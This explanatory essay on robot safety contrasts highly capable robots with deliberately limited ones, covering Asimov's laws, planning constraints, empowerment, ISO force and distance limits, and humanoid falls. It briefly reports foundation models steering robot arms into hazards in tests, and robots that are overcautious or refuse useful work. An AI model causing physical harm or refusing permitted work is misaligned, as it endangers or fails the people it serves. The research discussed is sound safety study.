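# Must robots be highly capable before they can safely interact with people?

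## The two arguments and where they come from

Robot safety is the branch of robotics concerned with keeping robots from injuring people. For decades, factories usually kept robots and people apart by fencing the robots off or fitting them with sensors that stopped them when somebody came near. Robots now also work in homes, hospitals and streets, where this separation is rarely possible, and two opposed views have formed about how to keep people safe without it. One view is that a robot is safe among people only if it is a *capable robot*, which perceives, predicts, plans and judges well across many situations and can recognize what people intend. The other is that people are better off with a *limited robot*, whose designers have restricted its force, speed, reach, tasks or authority and given it a few fixed rules to follow.

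Suppose a care robot looks after an elderly woman at home and brings her a heart tablet every evening. One evening, a visitor tells the robot that the woman has already taken it. A second tablet could make her ill, but so could missing her dose if the visitor is mistaken or lying.

One designer would respond with a robot that is better at finding out what happened. It could count the tablets left in the box, ask the woman herself, and take into account whether this visitor has been right before. Behind this design stands an argument for capability:

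1. To avoid harming people, a robot must predict the effects of its own acts.
2. People move, and they react to the robot, so those effects depend on what people do next.
3. People sometimes say what they believe to be false, so a robot that accepts every statement will sometimes act on a lie.
4. A safe robot must therefore perceive well, predict behaviour, detect deception and trust conditionally, which means acting on a person's word only as far as their record, their role, the evidence and the possible harm justify.

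Another designer would take the decision away from the robot. The tablets could sit in a dispenser that opens once each evening and then stays shut, whatever anybody tells the robot, and questions about a missed dose could go to a nurse by telephone. This is the argument for limits:

1. Every judgement a robot makes can be wrong, including a judgement about who is lying.
2. The damage from a wrong judgement depends on the force and authority behind it.
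3. A machine that cannot do much harm therefore needs little judgement to be safe.

Nobody appears to have set out either argument in full. The premises come from different writers, several of whom supply material for both arguments.

### What Asimov's laws presuppose

The best-known precursor of the argument for capability is the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, although they look at first like an argument for limits because they are three short rules. Asimov worked them out with the editor John W. Campbell in 1940 and first published them in the 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two.

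In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Clarke (1993) treated the stories as a thought experiment in engineering and asked what a robot would need in order to follow such laws at all. It must tell a human from another robot and an order from a casual remark. It must also have some notion of harm, which in some of Asimov's stories, early and late, includes hurt feelings. Even a plain order needs interpretation. In one story a person tells a robot to pull a bar "firmly", and the robot, being far stronger than a human, bends the bar and ruins the mechanism. In another, a robot snatches a little girl out of the path of a tractor so fast that it knocks the breath out of her. A flat ban on injury gives no guidance there until something has judged which injury is smaller. Clarke also takes from Asimov the question of whose orders count when the speaker, like the visitor in the kitchen, may be a child, a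 criminal, or a decent person who does not know what the order will lead to.

One of Clarke's cases closely resembles the tablet case. A person tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve it. Somebody drinks the milk and dies of poisoning, though neither robot knowingly hurt anyone. A character in Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* complains that the First Law leaves out the words "to its knowledge". With those words added, the law protects people only from harm the robot knows about, which is another form of the first premise of the argument for capability.

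People in the stories also learn to exploit the rules. Clarke points out that somebody could threaten suicide to pressure a robot to hurt a third person, and that an intruder could neutralise a robot guard by ordering it to wait. In "Runaround", as The Conversation recounts, a robot circles endlessly because an order to fetch some selenium conflicts with its drive to protect itself from a toxic gas. Its keepers break the deadlock by walking into danger and telling it that they will die without the selenium.

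*Evasive action* therefore covers two different things. A pedestrian who sidesteps a delivery robot evades its body, while the robot's keepers in "Runaround" and a lying visitor get around its rules or its attention. Being good at predicting the first kind of evasion helps little with predicting the second. A robot might forecast every step the visitor takes across the kitchen and still be unable to tell whether the tablet has gone.

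Clarke concluded that a set of rules cannot reliably constrain robots. He warned that delegating any decision that lacks defined data and a known procedure invites mishaps, and he wanted people to keep such decisions for themselves rather than give robots more judgement. His objection applies mostly to broad rules such as "do no harm", which a machine has to interpret, and hardly at all to a rule such as "never move faster than walking pace", which a simple sensor can enforce. His evidence also comes from fiction, whose author needed laws ambiguous enough to keep producing plots. The stories show that such failures are possible, but not how often they would occur.

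### Harm as something a planner can check

The following year, Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried to turn the First Law into something a program could verify. In *The First Law of Robotics*, they asked how to formalise harm, how an agent can avoid harmful actions without an unmanageable amount of computation, how it should resolve conflicts between its goals and avoiding harm, and when it should stop a human from harming herself. Their opening example is a construction robot that fills a pothole as ordered but leaves the steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

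Their answer to the first question separates two kinds of constraint. Some conditions are so bad that the agent must never bring them about, and for these they wrote dont-disturb. Others may lapse for a while provided the agent puts things right before it finishes, and for these they wrote restore. Let W₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives its order, and W₁ to Wₙ the states after each of its n actions. Then, for any condition C:

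- A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, wherever C is true in W₀, it is also true in every state from W₁ to Wₙ.
- A plan satisfies restore(C) if, wherever C is true in W₀, it is true again in Wₙ, unless the goal itself requires C to be false.

For the care robot, "she has had no more than one tablet today" belongs under dont-disturb, because an overdose can't be undone afterward. "The medicine cabinet is locked" belongs under restore, since the robot has to open the cabinet to do its job. Neither constraint requires the robot to fix what was already wrong, so if somebody left the cabinet open before the order came, the robot may leave it open. A dont-disturb constraint overrides a human order, so the robot refuses if it can't obey without violating the constraint, but a human order overrides a restore constraint.

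The planner handles the second question mechanically, by comparing the effects of each new action it considers with the constraints. When it finds a conflict, it can sometimes establish that the bad effect was already true, prevent the effect, or add a step that makes the effect harmless. For instance, a software agent that must free disk space first copies a file to tape and then deletes it. (Weld and Etzioni call this tactic "evasion", which is unrelated to people evading robots.) If none of these options works, the planner drops the action. The comparison takes little computation, because the work grows only with the number of effects times the size of the constraints.

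If the robot disregards a visitor who truthfully says the woman has taken her tablet, its planner starts from a W₀ in which she has had none. The planner finds that giving her one tablet breaks no constraint, so the robot hands her a second. The check ran correctly, but on a false description of the world. If the visitor is lying and the robot believes the lie, it does nothing. This fully satisfies dont-disturb, but she misses her medicine.

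Weld and Etzioni excluded such cases by assumption. Their agent starts with complete and correct information, and only its own actions change its world, so no one else moves around in it or lies to the agent. They listed weakening these assumptions as the most important work left to do. They only partly answered their fourth question. They suspected that an agent that watches over people's own conduct would annoy its users, and it might turn down useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. They also considered simple reactive machines that engineers make safe by careful design, but objected that the engineers would have to repeat the work for every goal and every user's idea of harm. That objection is fair for a general household robot, but it doesn't apply to a dispenser, which has only one goal.

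### Machines that are too dumb

In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), the Edinburgh computer scientist Alan Bundy made the argument for capability by claiming that the danger from artificial intelligence comes from machines that are too dumb. He reasoned that AI systems are often superb in one narrow area and useless outside it. People see a system perform well in that area, assume it is just as good in others, and use it for tasks it can't do. For example, a medical system might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it was never able to diagnose.

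Bundy's argument is partly a call for smarter machines. Bundy wanted AI systems to contain a model of their own limits, so that they could recognise when they had exceeded them and warn their users. The warning could be that the machine needs human help, or that nobody should use it for the job. Bundy's own example of a disaster avoided is of the second kind. The American Strategic Defense Initiative of 1983 would have let computers fire on suspected Soviet missiles within seconds, with no time for a person to intervene. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, and people had called off the response. Bundy and other critics argued against giving computers the authority to fire, rather than for making them better at recognising false alarms.

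On this account, a machine is dangerous when its competence falls short of its job. Designers can fix this by raising the competence or narrowing the job, so Bundy's slogan supports both arguments equally well. Bundy expected AI systems to stay narrow, but developers now control robots directly with *foundation models*, large AI models that they train on broad data and then apply to many tasks. A robot's competence can still fall short of its job, but this now creates a different kind of hazard.

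### Physical hazards and hazards of meaning

Engineers can measure a *physical hazard* as distance, speed, force or energy. A *hazard of meaning* depends on what things are and what is going on. For example, the same tilt of a kettle can fill a mug or scald a hand. According to Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, research on robot safety was until recently mostly about avoiding collisions and other hazards in the robot's immediate surroundings, so it mostly dealt with physical hazards. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, give household examples of hazards of meaning, such as handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old or leaving a blanket on a space heater. They regard the two kinds as ends of a spectrum. Hazards are closer to the meaning end the more they depend on context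 and the longer the harm takes to appear. The second tablet is far towards that end because the robot delivers it with the same movement as the first, and the harm comes hours later.

Limits on speed and force do nothing here, which is the strongest argument so far for requiring capability. But the kind of capability matters a great deal. *HazardArena* (2026) describes tests on a real robot arm running the control model π0, with 100 trials per condition. After training on harmless tasks only, the robot completed 89% of the safe instructions that involved handing something to a baby, and 82% of the matching unsafe ones. Across five kinds of task, it completed an average of 46.0% of safe instructions and 39.6% of unsafe ones, so the skill had carried over to the harmful versions. When the researchers added refusal training, average completion of unsafe instructions fell to 0.4%, while completion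 of safe ones stayed about the same, at 47.4%. Dexterity alone had made the robot more dangerous, and refusal training removed most of the danger, at least for these five kinds of task.

A model does not learn that lesson just by being generally intelligent. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) put six leading foundation models in charge of robot arms and gave them tasks with hidden or sudden hazards. The models caused or risked harm in about 9% to 77% of runs, for example by carrying a knife over somebody's hand. One of them, Claude Opus 5.5, dropped a phone into a bowl of water. A planner that checks only for collisions would have allowed that path. The tasks were designed to provoke mistakes, so the rates do not predict how often accidents would happen in an ordinary kitchen. But they show that a model able to control a robot across many tasks will not necessarily handle it safely.

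Written rules help somewhat. Sermanet and colleagues generated "constitutions", lists of rules for robots, from real-world data and tested them on ASIMOV, their collection of safety questions. The best constitution reached 84.3% agreement with the benchmark, ahead of human-written rules. That still leaves roughly one case in six wrong, and Sinha and colleagues think listing every constraint of this kind in advance is infeasible.

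### Preserving people's options

If nobody can write the list, perhaps a robot could do without one. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that robots should protect people's ability to affect the world, without any definition of harm in words. *Empowerment* measures how much influence an agent's possible actions have on what it can later perceive. In a given state r, for one step ahead, it is

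E(r) = max I(A; S′ | r),

where A is the agent's action, S′ is what its sensors register afterwards, I is the mutual information between the two in bits, and the maximum runs over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. When every action has a certain and distinct outcome, the measure reduces to counting. A person who can walk through any of four doors into four different rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Lock two of the doors and 1 bit remains. Tie the person to a chair and there are none.

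Salge and Polani matched three versions of empowerment to Asimov's laws. A robot that maintains the human's empowerment will tend to protect the human, roughly as the First Law requires. If it maintains the influence of the human's actions on its own sensors, it stays within reach and responds predictably, which stands in for obedience. Maintaining its own empowerment keeps it in working order. In one simulation, a laser barrier blocked a person's way but could not hurt the robot. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam, so the robot needed no specific rule about lasers.

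Part of the motivation was dissatisfaction with making robots safe by having them stop whenever a person comes close. The same research group's Scientific American essay, *Asimov's Laws Won't Stop Robots from Harming Humans*, points out that a care robot may need to catch an old person who falls, and that a robot should be able to push somebody clear of a falling object. A robot that stops when people are near can do neither.

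The proposal requires a very capable robot, one that can detect people, model what they can perceive and do, and predict the results. Salge and Polani also concede that their method works best for immediate consequences. A robot that looks only a few steps ahead would not distinguish between one tablet and two, since neither changes what the woman can do in the next minute. The formula also doesn't produce trust. In a video game that used the same principle, a computer-controlled companion stayed out of the player's line of fire because its model treated every action by the player as equally likely, including shooting the companion. The programmers mitigated this by adding an assumption that the player meant well. That assumption would leave a robot vulnerable to a visitor who lies.

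Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that the older measure has no clear connection with whether people can attain their goals. They start instead from the probability that a person will reach each of many possible goals, and add these up so that reliable options count for more than chancy ones. They then combine the results for several people so that a gain for the least powerful counts most. Their robot does not need to know what anybody wants, but it does need a model of how people behave when they want something. The work is theoretical so far.

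Some experimental evidence supports the concern about robots that interact with several people. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase the empowerment of one simulated user in small grid worlds. A bystander lost empowerment relative to a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of those worlds, depending on the conditions. More capable assistants did not always do more damage, and the choice of objective made a large difference. A care robot might similarly leave the patient worse off by helping the visitor.

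### Three claims that run together

"Robots need to be capable" can mean that usefulness requires capability, that safety requires it, or that a robot must have it before it meets people. Hardly anyone disputes the claim about usefulness. The dispenser cannot replace a tablet the woman drops or catch her if she falls. The claim about usefulness becomes a claim about safety only if failing to help counts as harm. Asimov's First Law includes a clause that forbids robots to let people come to harm through inaction. Much of the appeal of the argument for capability comes from that clause. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb has no such clause.

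Whether a robot must be capable to be safe depends on its job. A weak, slow robot with no access to medicine needs little judgement. A robot that can open the medicine cabinet and takes instructions from visitors needs much more, unless a separate system or person can stop it. In both arguments, a robot with more authority needs more judgement. They differ over whether a designer should adjust the robot's judgement or its authority.

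The claim about contact is the most demanding. If a robot can't meet people until it is competent, it may never become competent, because it learns how people move, react and mislead largely from being among them. Salge and Polani suggest that a robot which learns to take account of others would need something like the socialisation of animals and children. Sinha and colleagues note that teaching robots to behave safely in dangerous situations may itself put people in harm's way, because the training data must include failures.

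Developers can partly replace contact with people by training robots on text, images and videos of people, or by letting them fail in simulation. But Sinha and colleagues observe that learned simulators struggle to predict situations missing from their training data, and safety training needs rare events. Zhu and colleagues found that some models that worked smoothly in simulated scenes became overcautious when real people were present.

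The obvious solution is to let a robot interact with people while it has little force and authority, which could both increase as its record improves. Sinha and colleagues point out that soft materials help because they reduce the damage from inevitable control failures. This approach seems workable for physical hazards. But a soft arm doesn't protect a patient from being given the wrong tablet, so a nurse would have to check the proposals of a robot that is learning to handle medicine before anything reaches the patient.

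## Factory arms that work beside people under fixed limits

Robots have worked in factories longer than anywhere else, and engineers there have gone furthest in expressing safety limits as numbers. The early record shows that a machine is not safe merely because it is simple. In 1979, workers at a Ford casting plant decided that a robot was going too slowly, and Robert Williams, who was twenty-five, climbed into a storage rack to help. The one-ton machine kept working, hit his head and killed him instantly. *On Robots Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) describes this as reportedly the first time a robot killed a person.

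Two years later, a robot at Kawasaki Heavy Industries killed Kenji Urada, who had gone to inspect it because it was malfunctioning. A reader's comment beneath Schneier and Ottenheimer's essay quotes a newspaper report in which factory officials described what happened. They said that unhooking the wire fence around the robot would have cut its power, but Urada apparently jumped over it. He then set the robot to manual control and accidentally brushed against the on-switch, according to the officials. This could have happened without the robot detecting him. The essay repeats a legal scholar's claim that the robot chose to push Urada into another machine as "the most efficient way to eliminate the threat", but this is very unlikely.

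Both machines were limited to a narrow job, but nobody had limited their force, and they could not sense that a person was in the way. The fence at Kawasaki protected people only as long as they opened it as intended. Urada's jump got around a safety rule, though he seems to have meant no harm.

Schneier and Ottenheimer report 41 recorded deaths from workplace robots in the United States between 1992 and 2017, and they think the true number is higher. The figure does not separate fenced robots from robots that share a workspace with people, or account for how many robots were in use, so it can't show whether the methods that have since replaced many fences are safer. The case for those methods rests on physics and laboratory measurements rather than injury statistics.

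### What the current standard covers

These methods are now part of ISO 10218, the International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition of its second part, which covers complete installations, includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work alongside people (ISO, 2025). The European Union listed the new edition as a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* (2026). Manufacturers who follow it can therefore presume that their machines meet the legal safety requirements the standard covers.

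ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can be collaborative, meaning the arm together with its tool, workpiece and program. According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the old term was risky because manufacturers had given these arms light structures and rounded edges, and buyers could easily conclude that such an arm was safe whatever it was doing.

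The standard also accepts less reliable controls on robots that can do less damage. ISO now puts robots too weak to pose a significant hazard in a separate class, with lower requirements for their control systems. Engineers grade the reliability of a safety function from a, the lowest level, to e. IBF Solutions gives b as the usual level for robots in this class. For other robots, the default is d for functions such as the protective stop, which halts the machine when a sensor detects somebody.

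Where there is no fence, factories mostly protect people from robot arms in two ways. They keep a moving robot away from people, or they allow contact but limit how hard the robot can hit.

### Keeping a distance

In *speed and separation monitoring*, sensors measure how far away people are, and the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, set out the minimum gap as a sum:

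S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is the distance the person can cover while the robot reacts and brakes.
- S_r is the distance the robot covers before it begins to brake.
- S_s is the distance it covers while braking.
- C is an intrusion allowance, for how far a hand or arm can enter the monitored area before the sensor registers it.
- Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

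Suppose a worker walks towards an arm at 1.6 m/s. The arm is moving towards the worker at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react and then 0.3 s to stop. The worker can cover 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m in that time. The arm covers 0.1 m before it brakes. If it brakes evenly, its average speed while braking is half its starting speed, so it needs another 0.15 m, a simplification that *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot Arm* (2023) also uses. With an intrusion allowance of 0.2 m and a combined uncertainty of 0.1 m, the total is

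0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 1.19 m.

If the worker comes closer than that, the arm must already be slowing down.

Where no sensor measures the worker's speed, Bricher and Müller explain, engineers must assume 1.6 m/s in this calculation, or 2.0 m/s once the person is within half a metre. They must also assume that the person could start moving towards the robot at any moment. The controller does not need to predict whether the worker will reach for a screwdriver, walk past or try to trick it, because the gap is large enough for all of these. Speech is not an input to the calculation, so nothing a person says can make the arm come closer.

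Speed and separation monitoring is the most direct answer so far to the argument for capability. The effects of a robot's acts still depend on what people do next, but the method replaces prediction with a *worst-case bound*, a limit on how far a person could get before the robot has stopped. The bound holds whatever software chooses the robot's movements, so engineers can also use limits of this kind as safety filters for robots run by AI models.

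The method still needs a way to detect the worker, and Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, assign that job to sensing systems outside the robot. A slower reaction requires a larger gap; if the arm in the example took 0.5 s to react instead of 0.1 s, the gap would grow from 1.19 m to 2.23 m. But the sensors only have to provide fairly basic information, namely whether something is there and how far away it is. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (2021) covers distinguishing people from machines that enter the workspace, such as automated vehicles. As the title indicates, this improves efficiency. A robot that cannot tell the difference also slows down for the vehicle, which wastes time but does not injure anyone.

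### Limiting the force of a collision

Workers who share a task with a robot often have to be within 1.19 m of it. *Power and force limiting* allows the robot to touch them while it is moving, if it moves slowly enough to keep the force of contact below a limit for the body part it hits.

To find that speed, engineers treat the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness k. As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up, until both move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so this shared speed is m_R v / (m_R + m_H). The two masses together now have less kinetic energy than the robot brought to the collision. The difference is

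½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H),

and at that moment all of it is in the compressed flesh. A spring that pushes back with force F holds an energy of F² / 2k. Setting the two energies equal, with F as the largest permitted force, gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk).

A robot may move faster if it is lighter, or if it can hit only body parts that are softer or tolerate more force.

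*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists a force limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 0.6 kg for the hands and fingers. ISO doubles the force limit for contact that lasts less than half a second, except on the face and skull, so a brief knock on the hand may reach 280 N. The robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts, plus the mass of any load. An unloaded UR10e, a common factory arm, has about 30 kg of moving parts, so its effective mass is 15 kg. The reduced mass of the arm and hand together is 15 × 0.6 / 15.6 = 0.577 kg, and the permitted speed is 280 / √(0.577 × 75,000), or about 1.35 m/s.

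That result assumes that the hand can recoil. A hand lying on a table underneath the arm cannot, so it behaves like an immovable object and μ rises to the robot's full 15 kg. The limit of 140 N applies because the pressure may continue. The permitted speed drops to 0.13 m/s, as Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) calculated for the same arm in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*.

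Zanella and colleagues found a weakness in the ISO standard. For a trapped body part, the standard lowers the force limit but leaves the masses in the formula unchanged, as if the hand could still recoil. For the UR10e arm, this permits a speed five times higher than if the hand is treated as immovable.

| Unloaded UR10e hitting a hand | Force limit | Mass of hand in the formula | Permitted speed |
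|---|---|---|---|
| Hand free to recoil | 280 N | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Hand trapped, ISO's method | 140 N | 0.6 kg | 0.67 m/s |
| Hand trapped, treated as immovable | 140 N | unlimited | 0.13 m/s |

Zanella and colleagues conclude that ISO's method may underestimate the danger to trapped body parts, especially necks, arms and hands, which are light and would recoil easily if they were free. A robot that follows a fixed rule doesn't need to judge each situation, but its safety then depends on the judgment of the people who wrote the rule, who can be wrong.

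The force limits are cautious. Many of them come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. Pain normally starts well before injury, which leaves a margin. But the volunteers were all healthy, and ISO's standard covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and have only working adults near the robot. An engineer could not simply apply the same limits to a robot that looks after a frail woman at home.

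Svarny and colleagues tested the formula by driving two arms, the UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa, down onto a force gauge 934 times. At the same speed, the force could more than double depending on where in its workspace the arm struck, and it was greatest low down and close to the base. The formula ignores position, so it overestimated the force in some places and badly underestimated it in others. The UR10e always bounced back after brief contact, whereas the KUKA stayed in contact and oscillated. Svarny and colleagues tested only downward movements and do not expect their numbers to carry over to other robots. They advise measuring the forces at the site where the robot will work, which the installer can do before anyone works next to it.

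### What the limits miss

The most obvious gap is the person's speed. A person running at 4 m/s covers 1.6 m in the 0.4 s that the arm in the first example needs to stop, which is more than the protective distance of 1.19 m. The force formula has a similar problem because v is the speed of the robot relative to the person. A worker who swings a hand at 2 m/s into a stationary UR10e exceeds the permitted 1.35 m/s. Zanella and colleagues ask what a stationary robot could do to remain safe if somebody runs into it. A more capable robot might see the runner coming and move aside, but it would need room to do so and would have to confirm that nobody was standing there.

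Force limits alone also don't protect people from sharp tools, because injury to the skin depends on pressure. According to Zanella and colleagues, the force limits assume a contact area of about one square centimetre. A force of 10 N is roughly the weight of a litre of water and only a fourteenth of the limit for a trapped hand. On a tip of one square millimetre, it produces 1,000 N/cm², a pressure that Zanella and colleagues associate with a needle. ISO therefore sets separate pressure limits, which IBF Solutions considers particularly important for sharp-edged tools and workpieces. A factory can manage this risk because the installer knows which tool the arm will hold. For a household robot that picks up whatever is on the counter, the contact area changes with each object, so the robot would have to recognise a knife before it could choose a safe speed.

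Trapping is also a problem after the collision. A robot's *safe state* is a condition it can enter when something goes wrong so that it no longer endangers anyone. A humanoid robot may fall over if its power is cut, but an arm bolted to the floor normally has a good safe state because it can stop where it is. If it stops on top of somebody's hand, however, the hand stays trapped. ISO therefore sets requirements for moving a robot without drive power.

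People also hurt themselves by reacting to robots. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which unexpected robot movements made people jerk involuntarily. Someone who jumps away from a slow and gentle arm may still hit a shelf. The force limits don't prevent this. Preventing it requires some idea of how people will respond, which gives some support to the argument for capability, but a rough estimate can be enough. Researchers measured how often people flinched at different robot speeds and distances, and used the results to make a controller that keeps the probability of a flinch within a chosen range. They also found that people quickly got used to the robot.

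Finally, the collision model stops at the moment of greatest compression, so it leaves out what happens afterward. Hamad and colleagues describe crash tests of mobility devices and service robots, using dummies, that predicted severe head injuries from the fall after the impact. Zanella and colleagues write that current standards do little to address long contact, such as carrying a heavy part together with a robot, which can strain muscles and joints without any collision.

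### Buying back the speed

A robot that is switched off satisfies all of these limits, as Zanella and colleagues remark, so it matters how much the limits slow a working robot. They calculated this for a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, with no gripper or load attached. If the robot could detect which part of the body it might hit and whether the person was free to recoil, it could approach the chest of a person who was free to recoil at an average of about 1.5 m/s. With neither piece of information, it has to treat every possible collision as a blow to a trapped face, which limits it to 0.10 m/s. For nine of the twelve body regions in the standard, the worst-case assumptions cut the permitted speed to 5–7% of what full information would allow. Many small manufacturers accept this because a slow robot is cheaper and simpler than a reliable system for tracking people.

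Better perception can recover some of the loss without changing the limits. Bricher and Müller combined the two methods on a KUKA arm that tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked on the same block. A depth camera and a neural network located the person's body parts. The arm moved at up to 1.6 m/s while the person was far enough away, and slowed as they came closer to a speed at which a collision would stay within the force and pressure limits. It finished the job up to 35% faster than an arm that always moved at the lowest speed, and over 15% faster than one that slowed down when a laser scanner detected someone. The trial involved one person and one task, and Bricher and Müller say their system is neither certified nor ready for use.

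In this experiment, capability made the robot faster but did not make it safer. It also introduced a new way to fail, because an arm that speeds up when it detects nobody depends on its camera being right. An arm that always moves slowly is just as safe if its camera breaks. One of the networks that Bricher and Müller tested failed to find the person in certain poses. Beyond 5 m from the camera, position errors could exceed half a metre. Engineers can add a measured error to the protective distance, but adding distance does not help if the system misses the person entirely.

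Certification requires the sensing to meet the same reliability levels as a brake or an emergency stop. In February 2026, Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* announced what the company calls the first certified industrial arm that can work at high speed without a fence. The arm has built-in proximity sensors, a reach of 0.9 m and a top speed of 10 m/s, and it slows down when something approaches. All of its safety functions are certified to level d. The company describes the sensing as range-based, meaning that it measures how close an object is, which is easier than recognising a face or a hand.

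The protective distance still limits how fast such an arm can move near people. With the reaction time of 0.1 s from the first example, an arm moving at 10 m/s would travel a metre before it began to brake, so it could use its top speed only when nobody was near. The certificate covers only the arm, under the first part of ISO 10218. Fitting a blade to the arm creates a new application, which somebody must assess under the second part before people work beside it.

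## Humanoids that fall when they are switched off

A two-legged robot stands only while its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power, a long-standing way to make machines safe, can make it fall. In a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report, Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warned that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you". Switching off such a robot does not put it in a safe state, so its designers have to build one in.

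Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, makes Digit, a humanoid that moves bins and parts in warehouses and factories. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes its several attempts at a safety system for the robot. The third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but losing contact with the controller could then make the robot fall. They next put a safety computer inside the robot that can intervene if the main control software has a bug or makes a bad decision.

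They also added a *category 1 stop*, which keeps the motors running until the machine has come to rest and then cuts the power, whereas a category 0 stop cuts it at once. This lets the robot stop without falling when someone presses the stop button or the radio link is lost, but not when the battery dies or a knee breaks, because it needs both power and working legs to stay upright. Agility decided these measures were still not enough and kept every Digit it deployed behind barriers.

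A humanoid therefore needs some capability merely to stop. But the capability in question is balance, which requires no understanding of what people intend.

### How hard a humanoid falls

Take a robot that weighs 80 kg and stands 1.8 m tall, and treat it as a uniform rod that tips over around its feet. Its centre of mass starts 0.9 m above the floor, so the fall releases

E = mgh = 80 × 9.81 × 0.9 = 706 J.

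All of this becomes energy of rotation, ½ (mL²/3) ω², where L is the robot's height and ω its rate of turning. Setting this equal to mgL/2 gives ω² = 3g/L, and the head, at distance L from the feet, reaches the floor at

v = ωL = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.8) = 7.3 m/s,

or about 26 km/h. The mass cancels out, so a lighter robot of the same height lands just as fast, though with less energy.

The brief knock of 280 N that ISO allows on a free hand stores about half a joule in the flesh. A bystander would absorb only part of the fall's 706 J, because much of it would go into the floor and the robot would hit a standing person before it had fallen all the way. But even a tenth of it is more than a hundred times the energy of that knock. ISO's limit is cautious, so the ratio doesn't measure how badly somebody would be hurt, but it does make it very unlikely that padding alone could make a full-size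 fall harmless.

The fall is also slow enough that somebody who was out of reach when the robot failed could walk underneath it before it lands. From a lean of 5°, the rod takes about 1.3 s to reach the floor, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about two metres in that time.

If engineers enlarge a robot by a factor s in every direction, its mass is multiplied by s³ and the height of its centre of mass by s, so the energy of a fall is multiplied by s⁴. The first three rows of the table apply this to the same design at different sizes. The last row applies the rod model to Agility's newest humanoid, Digit 5, using the height and weight in techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*.

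| Robot | Height | Mass | Energy of the fall | Speed of the head at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half size | 0.90 m | 10 kg | 44 J | 5.1 m/s |
| Three-quarter size | 1.35 m | 34 kg | 223 J | 6.3 m/s |
| Full size | 1.80 m | 80 kg | 706 J | 7.3 m/s |
| Digit 5 | 1.81 m | 129 kg | 1,145 J | 7.3 m/s |

### Three metres

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. His essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) gives a reason that the rod model leaves out. Tendons in human legs store energy and return it with the next step, but most humanoids have stiff legs and powerful motors, which add a great deal of energy whenever the robot begins to lose its balance. If the correction works, the legs get rid of that energy by pushing against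 the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds, but if it fails, they swing through the air at high speed and hit whatever is in their path.

A reader asked why the robot could not switch off its motors once it sensed it was falling. Brooks replied that the limbs would already be moving, so they would still land like an axe.

Brooks also thinks that small humanoids mislead people, who stand next to one, feel safe, and assume that a larger version is nearly ready. He argued that it isn't, because mass grows with the cube of height, which makes a robot twice as tall eight times as dangerous. That factor is too low, because eight times the mass needs eight times the force for the same acceleration, but energy also depends on the distance over which the force acts, which doubles too. The energy is therefore sixteen times as great, even before adding the thicker legs that he expects a larger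 robot to need.

The three-metre distance is a rule of thumb. Digit 5 can reach 2.2 m, so if it toppled with its arms raised, somebody three metres away would have less than a metre to spare. Brooks has a commercial background in robots that don't walk, but his argument is mostly physics, and he was once too close to an earlier Digit when it fell. He conceded to another reader that Digit stores some energy as it walks, which suggests that his criticism of stiff legs applies less to Digit. He predicted that nobody would certify humanoids for areas with people in them until somebody invented a much safer way of walking on two legs.

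### A standard based on what happens without power

ISO is preparing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", regardless of how many legs or wheels they have. ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

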